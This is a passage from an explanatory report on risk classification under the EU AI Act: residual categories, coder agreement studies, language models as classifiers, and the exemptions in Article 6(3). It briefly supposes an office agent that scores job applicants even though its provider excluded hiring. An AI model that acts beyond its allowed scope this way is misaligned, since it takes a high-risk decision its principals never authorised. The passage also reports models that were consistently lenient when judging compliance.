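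*Regional and educational disparities in inaccurately coded deaths in Sweden, 1997–2023* (Gray, Allebeck and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.5 million death records and reports that 25.5% of Swedish deaths in 2023, about 24,100 people, had a garbage code. Carvalho (2026), in *Garbage codes as the underlying cause of death*, found 46.3% for the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro in the same year. *Chronic Disease and Disability in the United States* gives 12.6% for the country, ranging from 8.4% in South Dakota to 21.3% in Alabama. Carvalho cites an estimate that mortality data become unreliable once the share passes 10%, as it does in all three places.

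Garbage codes are also more common for some groups than for others. In Sweden in 2023, they accounted for 26.9% of deaths among the least educated people and 24.0% among the most educated. In Rio, a Black person's death was 17% more likely to be given a garbage code than a White person's, after Carvalho adjusted for age, sex, place and year. Dropping deaths with garbage codes therefore excludes a larger share of deaths among the least educated Swedes and among Black people in Rio.

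Researchers can partly correct for vaguely recorded causes of death by reassigning those deaths to likely causes. For example, if "cancer, site unspecified" is common wherever recorded breast cancer is rare, some of the unspecified deaths were probably from breast cancer. Among the least educated Swedes, this kind of correction moved lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia, from 31st to 10th in the 2023 ranking of causes. A health ministry that relied on the uncorrected ranking would have had little reason to worry about these infections.

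The repair works only if the vague code still holds some information. Carvalho sorts garbage codes into four levels on this basis, from those that could belong to any major group of causes, such as unspecified septicaemia, to those missing only a detail, such as a stroke of unknown type. In Rio, 22.9% of all deaths in 2023 were at the worst level and 13.4% at the best. *A composite metric for assessing data on mortality and causes of death* likewise calls the code for ill-defined causes "effectively useless for public policy", whereas a planner can still learn from the code for a cancer of unknown site that the death was from cancer.

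### Harmless, undecided or never examined

A use can end up in "minimal risk", the AI Act's bottom tier, in several ways. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first official review of the Act's lists, gives examples of two.

| How the use ended up outside the high-risk tier | Example | What a regulator can look up |
|---|---|---|
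| Someone compared it with the listed uses and found it less risky | Cameras that detect traffic offences | The Commission's published reasons |
| Its provider relied on the exit rule | The copier from the hiring example | A written assessment and a database entry |
| Someone examined it and put off the decision | Apps that offer AI companions | A note that the Commission is monitoring them |
| Nobody examined it | Unknown | Nothing |

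All four carry light duties or none, but for very different reasons. The Commission argued that traffic cameras mostly catch administrative offences, which have milder consequences than crimes. There is no argument for the uses in the last row. The Act doesn't require a provider to write anything down if it concludes that its system matches no entry in Annex III, so nobody can count the systems in that row or say what they do.

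Collections of AI incidents have leftovers too. For its review, the Commission took 3,791 incidents from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, an automated collection based mostly on news reports, for the period from January 2024 to May 2025. It sorted them into six groups:

1. outside the scope of the Act;
2. likely to come under the rules for regulated products;
3. likely to come under the transparency duties;
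4. hypothetical, with no harm so far;
5. possibly covered by a ban;
6. possibly covered by Annex III.

The Commission judged that almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or were covered well enough by other EU laws. These ranged from copyright disputes and privacy breaches to military uses. About 30%, or roughly 1,140 incidents, were examined more closely because they might fall under a ban or Annex III, and about a third of those were in Annex III's areas. None of the six groups was meant for harm done by systems that the Act covers but leaves in the bottom tier, although such incidents would show whether that tier is too wide.

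Even after the closer look, the Commission could not place some incidents because the summaries were too short. It didn't publish how many, using phrases such as "a smaller proportion" because, it said, the data did not support precise figures. That is honest about the data, but nobody can tell whether the next review has more unplaceable incidents or fewer. Slattery's team at least reported how often they had answered "other". Studies that estimate the number of high-risk systems also classify some as unclear, and some entries in the US government's inventory of AI uses have no label.

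### The intended purpose of a system that does everything

Classification under the EU AI Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its documents. Under Article 3(12), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke sets out, this includes the context and conditions of use. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that people can be expected to make of the system.

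A CV ranker has an obvious intended purpose, but the maker of a general chatbot may have named many purposes or none. Under paragraphs 10 to 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, providers should describe unambiguously what a system does and what it is for. If the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the whole system is high-risk, above all where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising, examples or product positioning encourages them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in every document.

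The main argument for this approach is that companies could otherwise avoid the high-risk duties by describing their products vaguely. A company that advertised "AI for recruiters" would have to meet all of those duties, while a rival that advertised "AI for everything" would have none, even if customers could rank applicants equally well with either product.

But the draft's approach fits the Act's wording badly. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and a provider that never mentions hiring has specified nothing about it. The Act also places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, while the draft treats foreseeability as a sign that a use falls within it. Article 25 has a rule for people who turn a general-purpose system that is not high-risk into one that is, so legislators evidently expected some general-purpose systems to stay out of the high-risk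 tier.

A provider can still stay out of the high-risk tier by consistently excluding high-risk uses. But every chatbot company would then add the same exclusion to every page, and a chatbot's tier would depend on how carefully the company had edited its website. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

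Suppose that the bakery chain in Lyon doesn't buy the ranker. A manager pastes 40 applications into a general chatbot and asks for the five best candidates. Once the high-risk duties apply, in December 2027, the bakery's position will depend largely on what the chatbot's vendor has written:

- The vendor advertises help with "every task in your business" and shows a shortlist of candidates as an example, but its terms of service forbid hiring decisions. Under the draft, the chatbot was high-risk before the bakery touched it. The vendor has the provider's duties, and the bakery has the lighter duties of a deployer, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.
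- The vendor describes a general assistant and never mentions hiring. The result is probably the same, because ranking applicants is an obvious thing to do with such a tool.
- The vendor rules out hiring in its terms, its manual and its advertising, and rules out the other high-risk uses just as clearly. The chatbot isn't high-risk. If the bakery changes its intended purpose to hiring, Article 25(1)(c) makes the bakery the provider of a high-risk system.

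In the third case the bakery takes on the duties of a manufacturer. It has to arrange the conformity assessment, write the technical documentation and register a system that it didn't build and can't look inside. The vendor stops being the provider of that system. Article 25 normally still requires the vendor to help by handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving the bakery enough technical access to test the system. But this duty doesn't apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the vendor out of the high-risk tier can therefore leave the bakery without the documents it needs to comply.

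The bakery would then have to stop or buy a tool made for hiring, which may be what legislators wanted. The rule works only if the manager knows about it, and someone pasting CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to think of the bakery as a manufacturer. If nobody tells the manager, nobody assesses or registers the high-risk use, and it continues unnoticed.

A single afternoon's use may also not be enough to change a system's intended purpose. Article 25 refers to someone who "modifies" that purpose, which might require a lasting change, such as a standard procedure for all the chain's shops. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should include examples.

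### Agents

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal in several steps, often using other software. Say the bakery's manager tells an office agent to fill a vacancy by Friday. The agent writes an advertisement, chooses who will see it, collects the applications, scores them and books interviews with the top three. Point 4(a) of Annex III lists several of these steps, but the manager didn't specifically ask for any of them.

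Schuster, Waidelich and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Classification and Compliance of AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, say that classifying general-purpose systems "remains complex". They propose a four-step procedure, test it on three real cases, and discuss how agents built on language models fit into it. Enzai, an AI governance company, interprets the Commission's draft to mean that a coordinating agent and the agents under it count as one high-risk system if they work together towards a high-risk decision. This is consistent with the Commission's example of a copying system that feeds a ranking system.

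Enzai's reading settles how many systems there are, but not whose purpose counts. If the agent's provider has excluded hiring everywhere and the agent scores applicants anyway to help fill the vacancy, it is hard to say who modified its purpose, because the manager set the goal and the software chose the method. Article 25 covers distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties who change a system's purpose, but doesn't mention a purpose the system arrived at by itself.

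The ban on fake nudes that legislators added in 2026 covers image generators made for that purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, if the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. For general-purpose systems, the ban therefore depends on whether the provider's limits work, whereas the draft guidelines on high-risk systems depend mainly on how the provider describes them.

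A similar test for hiring would check whether an office agent stops and says so when a task comes to scoring applicants. This would suit agents better than a test based on documents, which their users may never read. It would also take more work, because an inspector can read a manual in an afternoon but has to run an agent many times to find out whether it reliably stops.

### How a leftover use gets a name

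In the EU, the Commission can move a use out of the bottom tier on its own by adding it to Annex III under Article 7, but only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas. Adding a new area or a new ban takes an ordinary change in the law.

Article 112(1) requires the Commission to check once a year whether Annex III or the list of bans needs amending. The Commission must review whether Annex III needs new areas less often, first by 2 August 2028 and then every four years, according to its *Article 112* page.

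The first yearly review, dated 20 May 2026, left Annex III unchanged. Most of its evidence was a year old by then, since the incidents it covered ended in May 2025 and a public consultation closed that July. Most of the national governments that took part saw no need for changes and said it was too early to judge because the high-risk rules didn't yet apply.

The consultation drew 547 responses, and around 20% of them suggested additions or extensions to Annex III. The Commission says that a "substantial number" of the others considered the list adequate, but according to a footnote, this includes everyone who did not comment on the question. Those who skipped it may have been content, had no opinion, or run out of time. Counting them all as satisfied is what Star warns about, and it makes support for the current list look stronger than the responses show.

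Several uses came close to getting a name:

- **Therapy chatbots and AI companions.** One government and several other respondents raised these. The Commission found that most self-help chatbots fit no entry in Annex III, unless they are built to recognise emotions. The worst may fall under the bans on manipulation, and those that meet the definition of a medical device come under the rules for such devices. It will keep watching the rest.
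- **Debt collection.** The Commission thinks that these systems could come under the areas for essential services or justice, so it could add them without new legislation. It wants to see first how widely companies use them and what harm follows.
- **Tenant screening and car insurance.** Respondents pointed out both gaps, and the Commission promised to collect data on actual harm.
- **Licences for driving, firearms or explosives.** One government wanted to add systems that help officials grant these. The Commission found "scant evidence" for it.
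- **Political disinformation.** A significant number of the incidents involved such campaigns. They match the theme of the area on justice and democratic processes, but not clearly any of its entries. The Commission said its guidelines would clarify whether some count as attempts to influence voters.

AI companions are the hardest of these to add because it isn't obvious which of the eight areas they belong to. If they belong to none, the Commission can't add them under Article 7, however much evidence it collects, and the companies that make them would have no high-risk duties until legislators created a new area.

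Of the uses that the review found no category for, only fake nudes have since been named in the law. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people didn't cover the apps that make them, because the apps don't trick their victims into harmful behaviour. The European Parliament voted for the new ban on 16 June 2026, less than four weeks after the review. That is too soon for the review to have been the main cause, and the law's own explanation cites the spread of "nudification" apps, so public alarm probably did more than the yearly review to bring about the ban.

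### What a leftover category would have to record

Before it adds a use to Annex III, the Commission has to weigh several factors. These include how widely people use the system, what data it processes, whether those affected can avoid it, and whether it has already caused harm, as shown for example by reports or documented complaints to the authorities. Providers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months and have procedures for reporting serious incidents. Providers in the bottom tier have no such duties, so the best evidence of this kind comes from uses already on the list.

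The Commission filled the gap with news reports, which miss harms that nobody notices at the time. It has also asked national authorities to watch for systems that belong to one of the eight areas but match none of its entries. This could catch debt collection systems, but it would miss anything outside the eight areas.

Carvalho's four levels suggest a better way to record incidents. A doctor who writes "stroke, type unknown" gives researchers usable information, unlike one who writes "ill-defined". An authority that files an incident under "chatbot, other" likewise loses nearly all the detail. It could instead record that the system was a companion app, the user was 15, the harm was advice about self-harm, and no entry in Annex III closely matched. If legislators later created a category for companion apps, officials could count the old cases.

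Each record would also need the reason the case was left over: someone judged it harmless, someone put off the decision, or there was too little information. The authority should publish yearly totals for each reason, as Swedish researchers can do for deaths.

A duty to explain every unlisted system would be costly and would remove the benefit of the bottom tier, which exists so that the makers of spam filters don't have to fill in forms. The authorities could keep the records instead of the providers, and only when they handle a complaint or an incident. They could also ask a random sample of companies each year what AI they use and check the systems that nobody has registered. Such a survey is the only way to learn about the uses that nobody has examined, which are in the last row of the table.

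A random sample of unlisted systems would find common uses but miss rare ones. If one unlisted system in 100 were put to some dangerous use, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 87% of the time. If only one in 10,000 were, the sample would miss them all 98% of the time. To find rare but dangerous uses, the authorities would still need someone to report the first case and an official to record it as something more specific than "other".

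## Do different people put the same use in the same category?

Filing an incident under "companion app, user aged 15" instead of "other" helps later researchers only if other officials would file it the same way. Risk tiers also need to be applied consistently. If one lawyer calls a hiring tool high-risk and another doesn't, the provider's duties depend on which lawyer it asked. Researchers test for consistency by giving several coders the same cases and counting how often their answers match.

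### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement, the plain share of matching answers, misleads when one category is much larger than the others. Suppose two coders sort 100 AI uses, most of them harmless:

| | Coder B: high-risk | Coder B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: high-risk** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Coder A: not high-risk** | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 uses, but they would agree almost as often if each of them picked six uses at random to call high-risk. On average, both would then say "not high-risk" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the uses and "high-risk" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, a total agreement of 88.72%.

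Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two coders each called half of the uses high-risk and agreed on 90% of all the uses, the agreement expected by chance would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8.

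The low kappa points to a real problem, even though the coders agreed on 90 uses. Eleven uses received a high-risk label from at least one coder, but only one received it from both. A regulator would care far more about those 11 than about the 89 that neither coder called high-risk. Kappa does depend partly on the mix of cases, and the same two people would probably score higher on a sample with more high-risk uses.

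Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two coders. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same end points, can also be used with missing answers and with scales such as 1 to 5. The threshold for a good score is a convention. Krippendorff asks for 0.8 and allows tentative conclusions from 0.67, while the statisticians Landis and Koch call anything from 0.61 "substantial". A result of 0.65 is therefore substantial for Landis and Koch but too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's convention.

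None of these measures shows whether the coders are right, because two people who learned the same mistake in the same training course will agree when they make it.

### CSET's experiment with 361 people

In late 2020 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, tested whether ordinary people could classify AI systems consistently. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports the results. The 361 respondents were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They read short descriptions of real systems, such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and software that finds icebergs in satellite images, and made 1,831 classifications. The survey took them 11 minutes on average.

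CSET assigned each person one of four frameworks. Three of them had only two facets, impact and autonomy (how much the system does without a human). They differed mainly in their labels for autonomy:

- high, medium, low or none;
- significant, some or minimal;
- action, decision or perception, depending on whether the system acts by itself, recommends something for a human to carry out, or only flags information.

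The fourth framework came from the OECD's draft and had nine facets, including the sector, the user, the structure of the data and the system's tasks.

Aiken calls a classification consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level, and accurate if that level also matched the experts' choice. The table counts items, where an item is one facet of one system, such as the credit scorer's autonomy. It compares the best of the short frameworks, which used the labels "action", "decision" and "perception", with the long one.

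| | Best two-facet framework | Nine-facet framework |
|---|---|---|
| Systems classified | 8 | 7 |
| Consistent items | 7 of 16 (44%) | 32 of 63 (51%) |
| Accurate items | 7 of 16 (44%) | 30 of 63 (48%) |
| Consistent on impact | 5 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| Consistent on autonomy | 2 of 8 | 1 of 7 |

The long framework's lead comes from its extra facets, some of which are easy, such as recognising that a credit scorer belongs to finance. On the two facets the frameworks share, they are nearly equal, at 44% and 43%.

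People were much better at judging impact than autonomy. With the best short framework, the average respondent matched the experts on 73% of impact questions and 48% of autonomy questions. It is easy to imagine what happens if a missile defence system fails, but knowing when a human steps in takes more information. These results are fairly encouraging for risk tiers, since impact is the facet closest to them, but less so for laws that depend on how much a tool influences a decision.

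The descriptive labels for autonomy also worked better than "high, medium, low". In the first round, half of the respondents could also consult a rubric, a table that summarised the levels. Those without it matched the experts on 43% of items, significantly fewer than those who had it. When CSET asked for comments, the most common complaint was that the definitions were unclear, followed by requests for more examples.

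Sometimes people seem to have judged the topic rather than the system. One tool scored the quality of face photographs to help developers tell whether an image was usable. Of the respondents who used the long framework, 64% said the tool posed a risk to fundamental human rights. Aiken suggests that news coverage of face recognition may have influenced them. They were also reluctant to call any system non-critical, even when the experts had.

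The expert answers are a weak standard, though, because usually three to five experts classified each system, they disagreed on some points, and CSET merged their answers into one. For example, 76% of respondents rated the autonomy of a tool that predicts drug interactions as medium, while the merged expert answer was low. Aiken therefore treats accuracy as the weaker of the two measures. CSET also recruited 11 US officials, who matched the experts on 58% of items, compared with 52% for the online workers, but 11 people are too few to show that experience helps.

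The 65% threshold is also fairly low. If exactly 65% of people choose one of three levels, two people picked at random will disagree about half the time. Pairwise agreement, which measures this more directly, ranged from 94% on the impact of the missile defence system to 28% on the autonomy of two other systems. The 28% figure comes from the framework with four levels of autonomy, where people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

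CSET's notes on building the test, which the OECD (2021) published, describe two more problems. In an early batch of results, the long framework accounted for 48% of the incomplete responses, against 10% for the short ones, so its scores come from people patient enough to finish. The researchers themselves also had trouble with the sector, which sounds like the easiest facet. They couldn't tell whether a recruitment tool at a retail company belongs under retail, where it operates, or under administrative services, which is what it does.

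### Employees who classify their own systems

The respondents in CSET's experiment had no connection with the systems they sorted. Under the AI Act, providers classify their own systems. They know more about those systems than the respondents did, but they also often have something to gain from a low tier.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. They built an online questionnaire that leads the user through Article 5 (the bans), Article 6 (high-risk) and Article 50 (transparency), and two legal experts checked it. Eleven employees used it to classify an AI system from their own work while researchers watched. The systems ranged from heating controls to software that looks for fights in CCTV footage from trains. Another 67 employees then used the questionnaire on their own while the program logged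 their clicks.

The observed employees struggled with basic terms, including "AI system". "Safety component" was particularly hard, partly because other EU laws define it differently. Some people misread the bans. They considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, so they often chose the wrong tier.

Annex I caused the most trouble. To apply it, an employee has to know whether any of 20 EU product laws covers the product and whether that law requires an outside assessment. Schnitzer and colleagues think this is far more than most practitioners can be expected to know. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those mentioned the Annex I question.

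The study can't show how often people chose the right tier or agreed with each other, because everyone classified a different system and nobody independently worked out the correct tiers. The figure of 21 counts only people who noticed a problem, so an engineer who confidently applied the definition of "safety component" from machinery law would be among the other 46. Half of the observed group said they felt confident using the questionnaire by themselves, but that doesn't show they classified their systems correctly.

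In the logs, people opened definitions and worked examples most often. The law's wording was the least useful kind of support. Only six of the 67 clicked for an expert's contact details, although the group rated having an expert available as the most helpful feature. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of examples with their risk categories. The Commission's draft guidelines, which appeared after this study, are a start because they include pairs of nearly identical CV tools.

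### A decision tree that helped with the easy cases

A team at Delft University of Technology did use an answer key, though its test was small and based on a draft of the Act. For *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) recruited 16 people who work with AI, seven of them with a legal background. Each person sorted four cases using only the relevant articles, then four others using a decision tree, a series of 20 linked questions that leads to a risk tier.

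Four of the eight cases, such as a spam filter, were obvious because the draft covered them. The other four came from academic papers about difficult cases, including a device that detects a truck driver's tiredness and plays a sound to keep the driver going.

| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
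| Krippendorff's alpha, difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The gain in accuracy on obvious cases was only two more correct answers, out of the 32 that the 16 people gave in each round. Some of that gain may come from practice, since everyone used the tree in the second round.

On difficult cases, the tree reduced agreement to barely better than chance. This is probably because of its first question, which asks whether the system could significantly harm "fundamental rights and Union values". People who answer it differently go down different branches and may end up in different categories. For example, nearly half of the participants thought that software for recognising patients' emotions wouldn't seriously breach anyone's rights, so they classed it as limited risk. The rest thought it might, but that it would also benefit patients, so they classed it as high risk. In the truck driver case,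 some participants saw an assault on human dignity and chose the banned tier, while others saw a benefit to drivers and employers and chose high risk.

People's training also affected how they classified uses. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to call everything prohibited. Those with legal training agreed with each other less when they used the tree, even on the obvious cases, where their alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.43. The tree was most useful to people who didn't know the draft. It made them faster, but it slowed down those who already knew the draft.

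Hanif and colleagues wrote the tree's questions themselves, so a different tree might produce more agreement. But all of their alpha scores, with and without the tree, fall below the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions.

### Experts disagree too

Specialists agree more, but not enough to settle the question. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, judged 120 extracts from technical documentation. A language model wrote the extracts, each about a fictional high-risk system. Three people read each extract and scored from 1 to 5 how likely it was to comply with a particular article of the Act. This task differs from choosing a tier, but it also involves applying the Act's wording to a description.

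Marino and colleagues measured how far their raters agreed and got an alpha of 0.651. On one extract, about risk management for a credit scoring system, the scores were 1, 5 and 5. Much of the variation came from two people, one consistently strict and one consistently lenient, and alpha would have been 0.786 without them. The researchers kept these two people's scores, which was sensible because real market surveillance authorities will also have strict and lenient officials.

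In September 2026, some of the researchers who had tested the online questionnaire published a study of the law's text. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four colleagues then decided whether each one mainly addressed a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data, or required a process or a document.

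The preparation was unusually careful. The four wrote a codebook, practised on 21 of the requirements, and revised the codebook until their kappa reached at least 0.61 for every category. They then coded all 87, and Fleiss' kappa came to 0.69 overall:

| Category | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Demands a document | 0.73 |
| Demands a process | 0.66 |
| Addresses a risk specific to AI | 0.61 |

The order makes sense because a coder can tell from the wording that a sentence asks for a document, but needs to know how AI systems fail in order to recognize that it addresses a risk specific to AI. Agreement between pairs of coders ranged from 0.46, for AI-specific risks, to 0.83.

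The study's main result depends partly on how the researchers settled this disagreement. After a vote weighted by each coder's confidence, 27 of the 87 requirements in the Act's high-risk rules (31%) counted as addressing risks specific to AI. But at least one coder had seen such a risk in 44 of them (51%).

The four coders all worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution. The paper acknowledges that their agreement shows only that people like them can apply the codebook consistently. Lawyers might have agreed with each other just as often and produced a different list.

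### Language models as coders

A language model can classify thousands of systems at little cost, so companies and regulators have good reason to try one. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, mistral-small3.2, on 339 invented scenarios. For each scenario, the software looked up relevant articles of the Act, and the model then chose one of four tiers.

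The table gives three scores for each tier. Precision is the share of scenarios the model placed in the tier that actually belong there. Recall is the share of scenarios belonging in the tier that the model placed there. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
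| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model did well on the two upper tiers, which the Act describes in detail. It classified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios correctly and put most of the rest under limited risk. In total it labelled about 145 scenarios as limited risk, although only 84 belonged in that tier.

One reason is that minimal risk is a residual category with no description of its own, so the model had nothing to match a spam filter against. Limited risk is barely better defined, and Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that the Commission's pyramid does not provide a comprehensive classification.

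The answer key's definition of limited risk is also questionable. Davvetas and colleagues based the tier on Articles 50 and 10, but Article 10 sets data rules for high-risk systems. They also describe the tier as covering systems in or near critical domains that do little harm, yet a shop's chatbot can have Article 50 duties without being in or near a critical domain. A coder who followed the law closely could therefore be marked wrong.

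The high scores on the upper tiers also need a caveat, because another language model wrote the scenarios after the researchers had told it which tier each one should illustrate. The test therefore measures how well one model classifies another model's typical examples of banned or high-risk systems, which are easier to classify than real cases. Even so, a few scenarios were borderline. Davvetas and colleagues admit that a system that manipulated social media content to influence voters could be either high-risk or prohibited.

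A larger model would probably score better on the upper tiers, but it would still lack a clear rule for separating limited from minimal risk. Labelling the Article 50 duties separately from the risk tier would avoid the problem.

Marino and colleagues also gave their 120 extracts to ten language models and compared the models' scores with the median of the three human scores. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a weighted kappa of 0.86 and was within one point of the median on all but seven extracts. The weakest, o3 mini, reached 0.62. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

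The best model's 0.86 isn't comparable with the experts' 0.651, so the two figures don't show that the model agreed with lawyers more than they agreed with each other. A median hides the differences between strict and lenient scorers, and a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

Models can also err consistently in one direction. The weakest model scored above the human median on 54% of the extracts and below it on under 2%, so when it was wrong, it was almost always too generous. A lenient model affects every file, not just the share that one lenient lawyer would read. Running the same model twice wouldn't reveal the leniency, because the two runs would mostly agree.

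Buying a specialist tool doesn't guarantee better answers. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 expert-written questions about the Act to five purpose-built assistants and three general ones. Only two of the purpose-built assistants consistently beat the general ones. The test also included a simulated user who objected that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked the assistant to think again. This matters for classification because a provider who doesn't like the answer "high-risk" may well argue, and a tool that changed its answer in response would be worse than no tool.

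### Why written rules never suffice

A more detailed rulebook reduces disagreement only up to a point, as the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel showed. His *What is ethnomethodology?* (1967) describes a project on how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. Two graduate students went through more than 1,500 of the clinic's folders and filled in a coding sheet for each.

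The students could never code the folders from the instructions alone. To decide what a note meant, they drew on what they already knew about how such clinics work. They let small mismatches pass, or assumed that a rule also covered similar cases. The project was supposed to find out how the clinic worked, so the coders' assumptions had become part of its findings. Garfinkel didn't think the students were careless. He saw no way to remove such judgements, because any further instruction would also have needed interpretation.

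In the same chapter Garfinkel takes up the example of a general statement about eighteenth-century naval tactics. The statement holds only under certain conditions, such as the state of ships' guns at the time, and a historian can't list all of these conditions.

The Commission's draft guidelines settle how to classify a hiring tool that labels CVs "useful" or "less useful". If another vendor's tool colours or sorts the CVs instead, someone still has to decide whether it belongs in the same category.

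Librarians have measured for decades how consistently different people categorize the same item. Indexers assign subject headings to books and articles from a fixed list, with a manual and often years of training. A common measure of consistency is the number of headings two indexers share divided by the number of different headings they used between them. If each assigns six headings and four are the same, they have used eight in total, so their consistency is 50%. Results range from around 10% to around 80% across studies.

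In the best-known study of indexing consistency, Funk and Reid (1983) compared the two sets of labels given to 760 articles that had been indexed twice for Medline, the database of medical articles. The indexers were professionals who used the same vocabulary and manual every day. Their consistency was about 75% for routine labels that they tick off for almost every article, such as whether the subjects were human or animal. It was about 48% for main subject headings, and only about a third when they also had to agree on a subheading.

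The pattern resembles the results for AI, where people agree on plain facts and disagree more as the categories become finer. It suggests that a form for AI uses should include as many factual questions as possible, such as whether the tool's output contains a score, and keep judgement questions few and clearly marked. It also suggests that a second coder should answer the judgement questions, because even good coders with a good manual will differ on them.

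Requiring a minimum level of agreement can also backfire. In 1966 the sociologist Julius Roth published a coder's account of a project that held regular reliability checks. The coders thought the categories were arbitrary and came to hate the checks, so on checking days they colluded to reach the reliability score of 0.70 that the project needed to continue. A regulator that demands a minimum kappa from companies or inspectors could prompt the same collusion. It would learn more from a list of the cases on which coders disagreed, since those show which words in the rules need another example.

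## What happens when the regulated organisation does the sorting?

Roth's coders cheated to get rid of a tedious check. A company that classifies its own AI system has more at stake, because a high-risk classification brings a conformity assessment and years of documentation instead of a short form. Yet almost every scheme lets the organisation that would bear the duties decide first whether they apply. One reason is that outsiders rarely know a system well enough to classify it, and no regulator has the staff to examine every CV tool before it goes on sale.

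### The four conditions in Article 6(3)

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out the EU's exit rule, which exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To be exempt, a system must also meet at least one of four conditions. The examples in the middle column come from the Act's preamble.

| Condition | Example in the Act | A hiring version |
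|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Spotting duplicate applications | Notices that someone has applied twice |
| (b) It improves the result of work that a person has already finished | Polishing the language of a document | Corrects a rejection letter that a recruiter wrote |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review | Checking whether a teacher's marks departed from that teacher's usual pattern | Points out that a manager has stopped interviewing career changers |
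| (d) It prepares for an assessment | Translating or indexing files | Translates applicants' certificates |

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, as the CV ranker does. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), tools for credit, migration and policing usually profile people in some way too, so the exemptions are unavailable to much of Annex III.

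The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss the exit rule at length, including how to stop companies from using it to evade the law. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* explains that the Commission wants a narrow reading because it regards the rule as an exception to a regime that protects fundamental rights. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) concludes that the list of conditions appears to be exhaustive, so a provider can't simply argue that its system is harmless. It adds that a provider that does meet a condition needn't assess the risk separately.

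In practice, the exemption depends on what a system does and hardly at all on how much harm it could do. Software that translates an asylum seeker's documents might qualify as preparatory, although a bad translation could cause the claim to fail. A tool that scores applicants for a Saturday job in a bakery can't qualify, because scoring people is profiling.

Human review doesn't lower a system's tier by itself. But according to the law firm Freshfields, the degree of human involvement can support a provider's argument that its tool is exempt because it only does limited or preparatory work.

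Some functions treated as not high-risk are harder to judge than they look. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, a summary for businesses, lists summarising documents among the functions that may be exempt, along with formatting text and detecting duplicates. But summarising a long CV means deciding what to leave out, and a recruiter who reads only the summary won't learn about a year of relevant experience that it left out.

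Business groups have objected that the line is too vague. On 20 July 2026, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry complained that the Commission gives no clear criteria for "material influence", which makes it hard to say where one system ends and the next begins when software from several vendors works together. It also objected to the order of the questions, because a small firm first learns that its tool is presumed high-risk and only later that there is an exemption. By then, it may have given up on the tool.

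The Chamber accepts that CV screening and candidate ranking may deserve the high-risk label, but it wants to keep tools such as shift planners exempt when they only improve efficiency. The right category for shift planners is debatable, since a planner that fills gaps in a rota could also learn to give the best shifts to people who never call in sick.

### What the exit leaves on record

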